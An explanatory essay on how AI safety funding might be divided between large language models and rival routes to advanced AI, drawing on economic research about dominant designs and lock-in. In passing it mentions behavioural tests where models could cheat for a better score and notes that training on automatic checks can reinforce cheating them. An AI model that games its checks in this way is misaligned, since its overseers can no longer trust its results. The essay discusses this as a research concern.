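# How AI safety research should be spread across competing routes to advanced AI

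## The problem of spreading safety research across possible kinds of AI

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund it, and most of the work they fund is on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind the leading systems of 2026. The first AI able to cause catastrophic harm may well be an LLM, but it may also have a quite different design, in which case part of the research will have been about the wrong kind of AI. A funder with a fixed budget therefore has to choose how much to spend on the safety of LLMs and how much on the safety of designs that may never lead to advanced AI.

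### Large language models and the research on their safety

An LLM is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. The structure of the whole computation is called the model's architecture. Most of the best general-purpose models use the transformer architecture, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A transformer's distinguishing feature is its attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning.

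Developers train LLMs in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores can come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as testing whether code works. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The phrase "today's LLMs" therefore refers to a design that is still changing.

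Safety researchers do several kinds of work on these models. Some test behaviour by putting a model in a staged situation, such as one where cheating would earn a better score, and recording what it does. Others work on interpretability, which means studying a model's internals, for example by looking for patterns of network activity that correspond to a particular concept. Others do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One example is honesty training, in which developers reward a model for admitting that it made a mistake or guessed, then check whether it still does so on new tasks.

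*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) comes closest to measuring how far safety research leans towards LLMs, though it does not divide papers by architecture. To study whether safety research pays attention to racial harm, Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave) and 18% about alignment training. Over the six years, the emphasis moved towards attacking and constraining language models. Agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies goal-directed systems whatever their design, accounted for 37 papers, or 1.7%. The count leaves out blog posts and online forums, where much of the theory appears, so the true share of design-neutral work is probably somewhat higher.

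The general picture seems reliable, though. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, published in 2025, the consultancy Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on adjusting the behaviour of pretrained models. This is a rough figure from reviewers who spent about two hours on each topic. Arb Research listed several assumptions behind that work, including that LLMs might scale to AI with general, human-level abilities.

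### What counts as a new kind of AI

The blogger Scott Alexander pictures AI designs as a family tree and asks how far back LLMs and their successors will share a common ancestor (Alexander 2026, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*). Two chatbots have a recent common ancestor. A system that kept deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) but dropped the transformer would branch off before 2017, and one that dropped deep learning too would branch off before 2010. The tree gives a rough sense of how far apart two designs are, but which part changes matters just as much for safety work, and "a new kind of AI" can mean three quite different changes.

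They may mean a new architecture that is trained in much the same way. For example, Mamba, which the computer scientists Albert Gu and Tri Dao presented in 2023, doesn't use attention. A transformer uses attention to draw on the text so far each time it produces a word, whereas Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new word. But a developer can pretrain Mamba on the same text as a transformer, with the same task of predicting the next word.

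Or they may mean a new training method. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, now has a start-up valued at $5 billion. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company wants to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, with the methods behind those game-playing systems. One such system, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning against itself, with no human games to copy. The network in this kind of system could be a transformer, but its training wouldn't start with a large amount of human text.

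Finally, they may mean a system that does not learn at all, in which programmers write the rules by hand, as they did in much of the AI of the 1970s and 1980s. Pure cases are hard to find now. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes an approximate one, a program called AlexNot that has no neural network. Given a few worked examples of a puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces them, and a person can read every step. The case is only approximate because inferring a program from examples is itself a kind of learning. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 a task. Together with a neural network, it reached 31.53% on the leaderboard of a public contest, and Case and Danger do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic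 methods.

These changes would disrupt different parts of safety research. Tools that read a transformer's internals may need rebuilding for Mamba, while behavioural tests could be used unchanged. A new training method might change what the tools find without breaking any of them. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira for the podcast *Doom Debates*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitating people. He expects them to be followed by "brain-like" AI, which would get its abilities from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. A system that copies people may pick up some human decency, but one that learns only from reward would not get it this way, and Byrnes researches what reward would produce an AI that people could live with. If AI were built from hand-written rules, much of interpretability research would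 be unnecessary because anyone could read the rules, at least while they stayed short.

### Being ready for a design without building it

Here, a route is a distinct way of building advanced AI, with its own architecture, training method, or both. Hedging means putting some effort into routes that look less likely, so that the outcome is tolerable if one of them turns out to be the one that leads to advanced AI.

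AI companies and their investors hedge by building or buying into more than one design, so that they own part of whichever works. A safety funder can hedge by preparing for the risks of several designs without helping anyone build them.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose LLMs have an 80% chance of producing the first dangerous system, and a rival design 20%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if LLMs win but 50% if the rival does, because nobody has worked out how to control it. The overall risk is then

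0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

A grant for safety research on the rival might cut its 50% to 40%, which brings the total down to 16%. Give the same grant to a laboratory that is building the rival, and the rival's chance of winning might rise from 20% to 30%. The total then goes up to 22%. (If the rival were the safer of the two designs, helping it along could lower the risk, and that is the argument for trying to steer development.)

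In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that brain-like AI will overtake LLMs. He wants people to prepare for it without building it, and writes of those trying to build it: "I desperately hope they continue to fail!" He hopes this lasts at least until somebody has a much better plan for making it safe. But anyone who understands a design well enough to make it safe may also have learned something about how to make it work. Byrnes also complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful already describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". A funder who wants to support only preparation therefore has to consider what a project would enable people to build, even if the proposal calls it safety research.

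### What the answer depends on

How much to hedge turns on four quantities, and nobody knows any of them precisely.

A funder needs to estimate the chance that each route wins, meaning that it produces the first dangerous system. Alexander gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as the LLM will arrive within three years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning will arrive within five. Those figures come from a rule of thumb that something which has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many again, so they aren't based on evidence about any particular rival. The chance that a new design arrives is also higher than the chance that it wins, because LLMs could become dangerous first, or nobody with enough computing power might take it up. Alexander expects the leading companies not to pursue new designs as long as LLMs keep improving with scale.

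The transfer rate is the fraction of the value of safety work on one route that survives if another route wins. At a rate of 0.9, ten million dollars' worth of work on LLMs is still worth nine million after another design takes over, so there is little need to hedge. At 0.1, it is worth one million. The rate depends on the kind of safety work and on the rival design. For example, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has started a laboratory to build AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Researchers could run today's behavioural tests on such a system, but if it keeps learning after a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

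The best allocation also depends on how fast returns diminish. The first researchers on a problem tend to find the easy results, leaving less for later ones to find. If returns fall steeply, even an unlikely route deserves a few people, because the first person there achieves much more than one more person on a crowded route. If returns hardly fall, the whole budget should go to the research that does the most good per dollar, averaged across the routes that might win.

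The remaining quantity is lead time, the time between the first clear sign that a new route will win and the arrival of dangerous systems of that type. With ten years of lead time, a funder could spend everything on LLM safety now and switch later, but if it were only six months, useful safety work on the new route would have to exist before that sign appeared.

Byrnes and Alexander both expect the lead time to be short, for nearly opposite reasons. Byrnes thinks the next design will need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming chip, and that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Alexander allows for a design that needs a great deal of computing power, but points out that the big companies already have it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up,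 which nobody would have to do again. Both forecasts rest on argument rather than measurement. Byrnes's figure is also far lower than other forecasts, as he says himself. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

### Two simple answers

Many people in the field settle the matter with a rule, either "work on what exists" or "spread the bets".

One argument for focusing on LLMs is that researchers can run experiments on them today. They cannot check whether a safety method works on a design that nobody has built, and that design may well never appear. Other designs would also have little time to displace LLMs if dangerous AI arrived within a few years, which is when extra safety work is most urgent. If it arrives much later, researchers will probably have a chance to study whatever has replaced LLMs. Google DeepMind plans its safety research on the assumption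 that the current paradigm (the shared methods and problems of the field) will continue. Even if that assumption fails, a fair amount of the work may carry over, and LLMs that people have good reason to trust could help to study and supervise their successors.

Spreading safety research across several routes appeals to people who doubt that anyone can predict which one will lead to advanced AI. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) called for different teams to work under different assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble today's. The argument holds even if LLMs are likely to get there first, as long as the other routes have a real chance and very few people working on them. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them will agree,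 when asked, that the methods might change a great deal on the way, but will then answer every other question as if they won't. If he is even roughly right, moving a few people to other routes would do little harm to LLM safety and would give an early start on problems that could otherwise surface with only months to spare. Most of the field would stay where it is, and Byrnes does not object to that. In the interview with Shapira, he said "Great. Go work on LLM safety" in reply to people who think LLMs themselves could wipe out humanity.

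## How one design wins among rivals

To estimate how likely each route is to win, a funder can look at how designs have won in older industries. Management scholars and economists have studied this since the 1970s, in products ranging from cement kilns to personal computers. Their central idea is the dominant design, the one that most producers adopt and that rivals must then match or displace.

### From many designs to one

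William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design from the history of the car industry. Early motorists could choose between steam, electric and petrol engines, between steering wheels and tillers, and between wooden and metal bodies. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) retells Abernathy's account, in which a design then appeared that suited a broad class of users, while earlier models had each suited a few. It combined features that earlier cars had introduced separately, so it wasn't a radical invention. Once it sold well, competitors had to copy it or leave the market.

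Effort then moved from product innovation (working out what a car should be) to process innovation (working out how to make one cheaply). A company has little reason to buy specialised machinery for a design that may be obsolete next year, but once the design settles, it can spread the cost of the machinery over many cars.

LLM developers also put a lot of work into making transformers cheaper to train and run, but in AI the product is hard to separate from the process. A carmaker can improve its assembly line without changing the car, whereas a developer who changes the training process usually gets a model that behaves differently. Safety researchers may therefore have new behaviour to study long after developers have settled on an architecture.

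In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi tried to explain why engineers at competing companies look for improvements in the same places. He argued that neither customer demand nor scientific discovery accounts for technical change by itself. Engineers work within a technological paradigm, an idea he modelled on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's paradigms in science. Economic and institutional forces help select the paradigm, but Dosi had no model that could predict which one they would select.

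Practitioners working within a paradigm share a body of knowledge, some of it unwritten, along with rules of thumb for making improvements and usually a basic model of the product (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995, *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*). Because people build on what they already know, they tend to look for new techniques close to the ones they use. Progress then follows a trajectory, a fairly steady path of improvement in a few characteristics. In aircraft, these included engine power, take-off weight, cruising speed and range. Civil and military aircraft followed separate trajectories. AI companies' steady gains from larger models and more data look like a trajectory too.

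A field can have a paradigm without a dominant design. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of the drug industry, where researchers share search methods but the molecules they find for the same disease can have quite different structures. AI could develop similarly, with everyone training neural networks but using many different architectures. Safety methods that work on any trained network would then remain useful, while methods made for one architecture would be useful only for some systems.

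### Evidence from cement, glass and minicomputers

Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman described the process as a cycle. A technological breakthrough begins an era of ferment, in which new designs compete with one another and with the old technology. The era ends when a dominant design emerges. Producers then improve that design in small steps until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), Anderson and Tushman followed the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They called a design dominant if one configuration, or a narrow range of them, held more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

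Anderson and Tushman found that a single standard generally followed each breakthrough where patents were not a significant factor. Sales always peaked after the standard emerged. But the breakthrough itself never became the standard, and standards lagged behind the best performance the industry could achieve.

Google researchers built the transformer in 2017 for translation. One half read the original sentence and the other wrote the translation. Most LLMs since then have kept only the half that writes. If other routes develop in the same way, a funder who pays for safety research on an early prototype should expect the winning version to differ from it. Research on what goals a system would learn from reward alone is more likely to stay useful after the redesign than a detailed map of the prototype's internals.

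Most of the technical progress in the three industries came during eras of ferment. If that held for AI, the largest jumps in capability would come before researchers knew which design they had to make safe. The recent history of LLMs fits this pattern only partly. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from scaling up one architecture, although training methods have also changed a great deal.

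An era of ferment has no standard length that a funder could apply to AI. Anderson and Tushman predicted that it would last longer after a breakthrough that made existing skills obsolete, and that it would get shorter with each successive breakthrough that built on existing skills. They also expected newcomers to set the standard when old skills lost their value, and established companies to set it when those skills were still useful. In their data, both the length of the era and the type of company that introduced the standard depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills.

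A company that trains transformers could apply most of its skills to Mamba, which doesn't use attention. Its experience with huge collections of human text would help less if the winning system learned from reward alone. If Anderson and Tushman's prediction holds, today's large AI companies and their safety teams would probably lead a move to Mamba, but a newcomer might lead a move to learning from reward alone. Funders who want to prepare for the second case may need to build relationships with young companies that have few or no safety staff.

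The four-year rule also limits how early anyone can identify a winner. Anderson and Tushman accepted that a dominant design is recognisable only in retrospect. A safety funder who waited for a design to meet the rule would probably use up most of the lead time, since dangerous systems could arrive well before a new design had held half the market for four years.

### Disagreements about what counts as a dominant design

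Murmann and Frenken reviewed every empirical study of dominant designs that they could find. Researchers broadly agreed that a dominant design is widely adopted and that competition changes around the time it appears, but they agreed on little else.

Some studies looked for a dominant design in a whole product, such as the helicopter, and others in one part of a product, such as the tape format of a video recorder. Even studies of the same part can differ in how finely they divide designs. Abernathy dated the petrol engine's victory over steam and electricity to 1902, and also called the V-8, an eight-cylinder petrol engine, the dominant design of the 1930s. Both claims can be true because the first compares sources of power and the second types of petrol engine. In the same way, the transformer could have won even if no single form of attention within it has.

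Scholars also disagree about why designs win. Some say the winner is the best compromise between the things users want. Others say it got ahead early and then gained from mass production or from the number of people already using compatible products. Companies can also manoeuvre a design into the lead, as JVC did when it licensed its VHS video format to many other manufacturers and beat Sony's Betamax. For some complex technologies, including nuclear power stations, the design emerged from negotiation among companies, governments and other interested parties. These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If the transformer won because it is the best compromise, a clearly better architecture should be able to replace it, but if it won mainly because of its early lead, a better architecture could still lose.

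Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* that companies often start leaving an industry in greater numbers long before a dominant design appears, so the design may not be what drives weaker companies out. They attribute much of these early departures to an "innovation shock", a product with unexpectedly high demand. ChatGPT looks like such a shock. Its success in 2022 made rivals hurry to offer their own chatbots, and that rush is only weak evidence that they had all compared the possible architectures and found the transformer best.

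Dominance can also be brief. One study in the review found a dominant design in aircraft only from 1933 to 1942 and in motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Designs then became more varied again as people found more uses for these machines. Helicopters and microcomputers instead became more alike. AI already has uses as different as conversation, robotics and protein design, so one design could dominate for a decade and then give way to several specialised ones.

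### Core components

Murmann and Frenken thought that many of these disagreements came from treating a technology as a single thing. They proposed treating it as a nested hierarchy of parts made of smaller parts. An aeroplane has wings, the wings have flaps, and the flaps have a skin held on by rivets. Each level can go through its own cycle of breakthrough, ferment and standardisation, so one level may be standardised while another is still in ferment.

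One test of whether two products belong in the same comparison is whether they work on the same principle. Aeroplanes get lift from wings and thrust from a propeller or jet, whereas a helicopter's rotor provides both. By this test, the two are different classes of machine, even though both carry people through the air.

Within a class of products, the next step is to list the parts and the functions that users care about, then count how many of those functions would change if an engineer changed each part. Murmann and Frenken call this count pleiotropy, a term from genetics. Parts with a high count are core components, and those with a low count are peripheral. A dominant design exists when most products in the class share the same core components, however much their other parts vary.

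Core components are hard to change because a change that improves one function may damage another. In one of Murmann and Frenken's examples, a product has nine functions and twelve parts. One part affects all nine functions, another affects five, and the rest affect one or two each. Suppose that a change has an even chance of improving each function it touches, independently of the others, and that it succeeds only if all of them improve. The chance of success is then

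- 1/2 for a part that affects one function
- (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 for the part that affects five
- (1/2)⁹ = 1/512 for the part that affects all nine.

These odds are too steep for real products, where a large gain in one function can make up for a small loss in another. But the general relation holds, and it explains why engineers tend to leave the core alone once it works.

Leaving the core alone also makes the search for improvements much easier. Early glider builders faced choices about nine features, including the number, arrangement and shape of the wings, which allowed 12,960,000 combinations. Settling four of them would have cut this to 6,000. The drawback is that engineers stop looking at alternatives to the parts they have settled.

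Core components occasionally change. The new part often makes the product worse at first, and engineers have to adapt many other parts before it becomes an improvement. Replacing a core component then starts a new cycle at that level, and Murmann and Frenken count it as a change of dominant design, or a technological paradigm shift.

The choice of core also determines which other problems are worth solving. Once petrol engines had won, engineers worked on pistons and fuel inlets. If electric cars had won, they would have worked on batteries and motors, and the work on pistons would have been of little use. Work on brakes or seat belts would have kept most of its value, because every car needs them. A safety funder would like to know which AI safety research would likewise stay useful if a different route to advanced AI won.

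### The levels of an AI system

An LLM can be divided up in a similar way if the hierarchy covers training as well as architecture. The levels below are ordered roughly by how much else depends on them.

The deepest level is gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which nearly all neural networks learn. This level looks settled, since every leading LLM learns this way. The architecture, the training software and much of the hardware are designed around it. Switching to a program such as AlexNot, which has no neural network, would change this level.

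Developers stack transformer blocks, often dozens of them, to make a model. Each block contains an attention mechanism and a small network that processes the attention mechanism's output. The block's design is mostly settled, though less firmly than the use of gradient descent. Some developers already build hybrids, which replace attention in many of the blocks with mechanisms similar to Mamba's that need less computation.

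The training objective is what the algorithm rewards or penalises. It is separate from the block, so a developer can change either one without changing the other. For pretraining, developers have settled on predicting the next piece of text. Post-training is much more contested, and the mix of human ratings, automatic checks and other signals varies from model to model.

Developers can switch between variants of attention from one model to the next, and no variant has won. In the original form of attention, the model compares each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Developers have tried many ways to reduce the computation or memory this takes, such as comparing each word only with nearby or selected words, or storing less information about each one.

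A superficial design change usually makes little work for safety researchers. With a new variant of attention, they might have to adjust the tools that trace how information moves between words, but could keep using their others. If a design such as Mamba replaced the whole transformer block, they would have to rebuild much more. If AI stopped learning by gradient descent, they could also lose the methods that shape a model's behaviour through training, including honesty training, and much of what they know about how trained networks go wrong. They could still test the AI's behaviour, but would have less idea what to test for.

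The level still matters less than what a piece of research depends on. A person who studies only attention could lose years of work to a change that most engineers consider minor. Murmann and Frenken argue that, in technology generally, an innovation that replaces one module of a system can be radical for the people who work on that module.

A change in the training objective can also be easy for developers but serious for safety. A company can move from imitating text towards learning from reward while keeping its chips, most of its software and its architecture. Yet training that relies mainly on automatic checks is more likely to reinforce ways of cheating them. The difficulty of changing core components protects safety research only when the research depends on those components. A funder who watches only for new architectures could miss a more important shift in training.

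Murmann and Frenken found that the literature mixes two meanings of "radical", under which an innovation either requires a lot of new knowledge or greatly improves performance. Separating them helps because the amount of new knowledge is the better guide to how much safety research will become obsolete, while the improvement in performance is the better guide to how dangerous the new systems may be. A new architecture that only matches the transformer could make many interpretability tools useless without adding much danger. Better reinforcement learning on an ordinary transformer could add much more danger while leaving most of those tools useful.

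### How well the comparison fits AI

The first difficulty is that AI has no agreed measure of market share, whereas Anderson and Tushman could count sales and installations. One could count models released, users, revenue or training compute. A small model that runs on millions of phones would have a large share of users but a small share of training compute. Among general-purpose language models, the transformer probably passes the 50% mark on every one of these measures. In a closer contest, such as one between pure transformers and hybrids, the result could depend on which measure is used.

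Frontier AI also has few producers, so their agreement on a design is weaker evidence that it works well or is cheap to make than agreement among dozens of companies would be. Two of them changing course could end a majority. Their choices aren't independent either, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

AI product cycles are also short. Companies release new models every few months, so a design that must lead for four years to count as dominant has to last through many generations. The transformer has done so, but a variant of attention might spread to most new models and disappear again within two years. A shorter test would count that variant as dominant, but it would also produce many more winners, most of them brief. Murmann and Frenken recommend that researchers state the time interval they use, which in AI can determine whether a design counts as dominant.

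Scholars disagree about how widely the theory applies, even outside AI. Some limit it to manufactured products with many parts, and others to mass markets in which customers want much the same thing. Anderson and Tushman applied it to any technology that patents don't hold back. AI seems to meet their condition, since Google published the transformer and its rivals have built on it freely. But a company that discovered a better design today might keep it secret, and outsiders would then see little of the era of ferment.

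The biggest difference for safety is that the first dangerous system might never go on sale, so it need not come from the route most producers adopt. In the industries Anderson and Tushman studied, the standard lagged behind the technical frontier, and in AI, dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier. A funder could be right that transformers will make up 90% of the market in 2030 and still be wrong to give them a 90% chance of producing the first dangerous system. The estimate for a rival route should also reflect whether one well-funded company could take it to the frontier alone.

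## Lock-in and the neglect of rival designs

A company is unlikely to take a rival design to the frontier unless somebody has already made it look worth the money. Economists have studied two reasons why even a promising rival may not reach that point. One is lock-in, where switching to another design has become too costly, even if that design is better. The other is that inventors gain little from working on a rival, so few people do it. Both affect how likely a rival is to win and how many people will understand it if it does.

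### How an early lead becomes permanent

Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more attractive as more people use them. One cause is that experience leads to better designs. Supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once early designs had spent time in the air. Another cause is compatibility, because a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out.

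The economist Brian Arthur modeled how increasing returns affect competition between two designs in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people replace their old equipment one at a time, in random order, and each picks design A or design B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment.

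Suppose that A's fans value A at 10 and B at 8, that B's fans value them the other way round, and that each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.5 to its value for everybody. At first, people pick their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random, like a tally of coin tosses. Now suppose that seven people have picked A and two have picked B. The next fan of B values B at 10 + (2 × 0.5) = 11 and A at 8 + (7 × 0.5) = 11.5, and so picks A. Everybody after that also picks A, because each choice extends its lead. A lead of five for either design always has this effect. At a lead of four, the trailing design's fans value the two equally and are assumed to pick their favourite.

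With these numbers, lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average, because the square of the lead grows by an average of one per adoption and the contest ends when it reaches 25. For example, if the lead is 3, the next adopter makes it either 2 or 4. The squares of those are 4 and 16, which average 10, one more than the square of 3. The same is true of any lead below five.

Someone who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people would choose, could predict that one design would take over but not which one. A design that gets two adopters ahead through early luck already has a 70% chance of winning, even though neither design is better.

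Undoing the result also gets more expensive with time. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would bring B's fans back to B. When A is 25 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.5, more than B was originally worth to them. Arthur adds that a government trying to keep both designs alive has little margin for error, because a subsidy large enough to revive the weaker one may drive out the other.

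Nothing is lost in this example, since the designs are equally good. Suppose instead that everybody initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and that each adoption of A adds 0.1 to its value while each adoption of B adds 0.5. Each person picks A, the better choice at the time, so B never gets the use that would improve it. After 20 adoptions A is worth 12, whereas B would have been worth 18 after the same amount of use.

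These results depend on the gains from use continuing. If those gains run out, both designs can survive. Some technologies instead get more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites fill up, and these tend to share a market. Chips and electricity can also run short, but a shortage raises the cost of every AI design that needs them, so it would help only rivals that need much less computing power.

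The adopters in Arthur's model also don't think ahead. Arthur found in the 1989 version that lock-in could get worse if they did. Developers who expect transformers to remain standard will write their software for transformers, which makes the expectation more likely to come true. Google DeepMind makes a related argument about the first-mover advantage of today's methods. On the other hand, nobody in the model owns a design. A company that owned a promising one could fund it at a loss for years in the hope of later profits, and a few AI companies are rich enough to do so.

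### Keyboards and nuclear reactors

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard, whose history the economist Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, and they hit the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the damage. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged its alphabetical keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished what became the QWERTY layout.

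QWERTY had only a small lead at first. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and some had a more sensible layout, with a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Touch typing emerged late in that decade, and people taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, even though their machines did not need it.

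David put this down to three conditions: the keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorised, the whole system became cheaper as more people used it, and typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Changing a machine's keys cost little but retraining a typist cost a lot, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that QWERTY was slower than a rival layout, which August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. Typists who retrained on the rival layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), pointing out that Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy's tests and that a US government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. If they are right, history explains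 why keyboards use QWERTY, but QWERTY did not beat a better design.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), Margolis and Liebowitz distinguished three kinds of path dependence, the influence of early events on later outcomes. In the first, early events decide between equally good options. In the second, they lead to a choice that people later regret but that was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. In the third, people end up with a worse design although they knew of a better one and could have had it. Margolis and Liebowitz accepted that the first two are common, but argued that the third, the only one that would show an avoidable mistake in a market, requires implausible assumptions. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that this classification was of limited use to historians and misleading about policy.

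Some predictions of lock-in have failed. Spulber (2008) recounts that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its market, but it did not. Laboratory evidence is less helpful. In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, people did not get stuck with the worse option, but Bozzo (2009) objected that the set-up lacked the increasing returns that David's argument depends on.

Nuclear power is a stronger case, though governments mattered more than markets in it. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, and these also lead among the plants under construction. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The economist Robin Cowan writes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that experts tend to regard other types as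 better than light water, and that heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first. He attributes light water's success largely to its early adoption and heavy development for US Navy submarines.

The U.S. government spent far more on developing reactors than any private investor spent on comparing designs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's research at about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, about 40% of the commission's research spending went to power reactors.

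Even here, nobody can prove that the losing designs would have been better, because nobody developed them as far. The same problem arises with other technologies. Arthur cites engineering studies from the 1970s which suggested that steam cars, if properly developed, might have outdone petrol cars, but he warns against relying on such claims. A review by Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for the claim that private markets lock in inferior technologies, but added that less is known about choices made outside markets. Choices between reactor designs are made largely outside markets, and so are most charitable funding decisions in AI safety.

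A safety funder needs something slightly different from this dispute. Whether a past choice was an avoidable mistake matters to an economist judging markets, but a funder needs to know how hard the present design will be to displace. If Margolis and Liebowitz are right, a clearly better AI design would probably break through, and its safety deserves more attention now. If David and Cowan are right, LLMs could stay in front even after someone finds a better design, and research on their safety would keep its value for longer. (Some people hope to use lock-in deliberately, to keep the field on a safer design.)

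### Why a planner can lock in too

In a doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, and the article *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), Cowan examined whether a single well-informed planner would avoid these traps by testing every design before choosing. In the thesis, a central authority picks one technology in each period without knowing how good each will become, and each improves with use.

The planner does better than the market on average, because it counts what a trial will teach later users. But it can still end up with the worse technology. Suppose it thinks design B has an even chance of being good. A good design does well in its first trial 70% of the time, and a bad one 30% of the time. If B does badly, the chance that it is good falls to

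(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 30%.

The planner may then sensibly turn to design A. Each period spent on A improves A and reveals nothing more about B, so the case for going back to B gets weaker even if B was the better design. A good design that starts slowly is especially at risk of being abandoned this way.

*Backing the Wrong Horse* shows that, with increasing returns, the planner eventually knows it will use only one technology from then on, whereas without them it can never permanently rule out the others. Simulations also suggested that stronger learning effects lead to earlier lock-in and a greater chance that the worse design wins. So the faster a technology improves with use, the more it matters that someone keeps trying the alternatives for a while. A large AI company choosing which architecture to scale up is in much the same position as Cowan's planner, and a large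 safety funder may be too.

### What a new AI design could reuse

Researchers introduced many of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1950s and 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when suitable data, software and chips had become available. The most important chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck a "hardware lottery", in which an idea may succeed because it suits the existing hardware and software, while a better idea that doesn't suit them may fail. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos explain in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) that deep learning's success then attracted investment in more data and computers, which strengthened its position further.

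By late 2026, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres and had trained many thousands of engineers to build and run large neural networks. How much these assets protect the transformer depends on which of them a rival design could also use.

A rival to the transformer that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, could run in the same data centres. One example is Mamba, whose central algorithm was designed for GPUs. Such a rival can also learn from the same text, so a developer who switched would mostly lose its trained models and the low-level software that makes attention fast. Those are expensive, but developers replace their models every few months anyway.

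A system that learned from reward alone could use the chips and much of the training software that LLMs use. The collections of text would be less useful to it, and it would need many more tasks and simulated worlds to practise in. LLM developers already build such tasks for post-training, so some of that investment would carry over. A program such as AlexNot, which solves puzzles by searching for short programs, would benefit much less from a GPU data centre. A design that needed as little computing power as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI could do without the data centres altogether.

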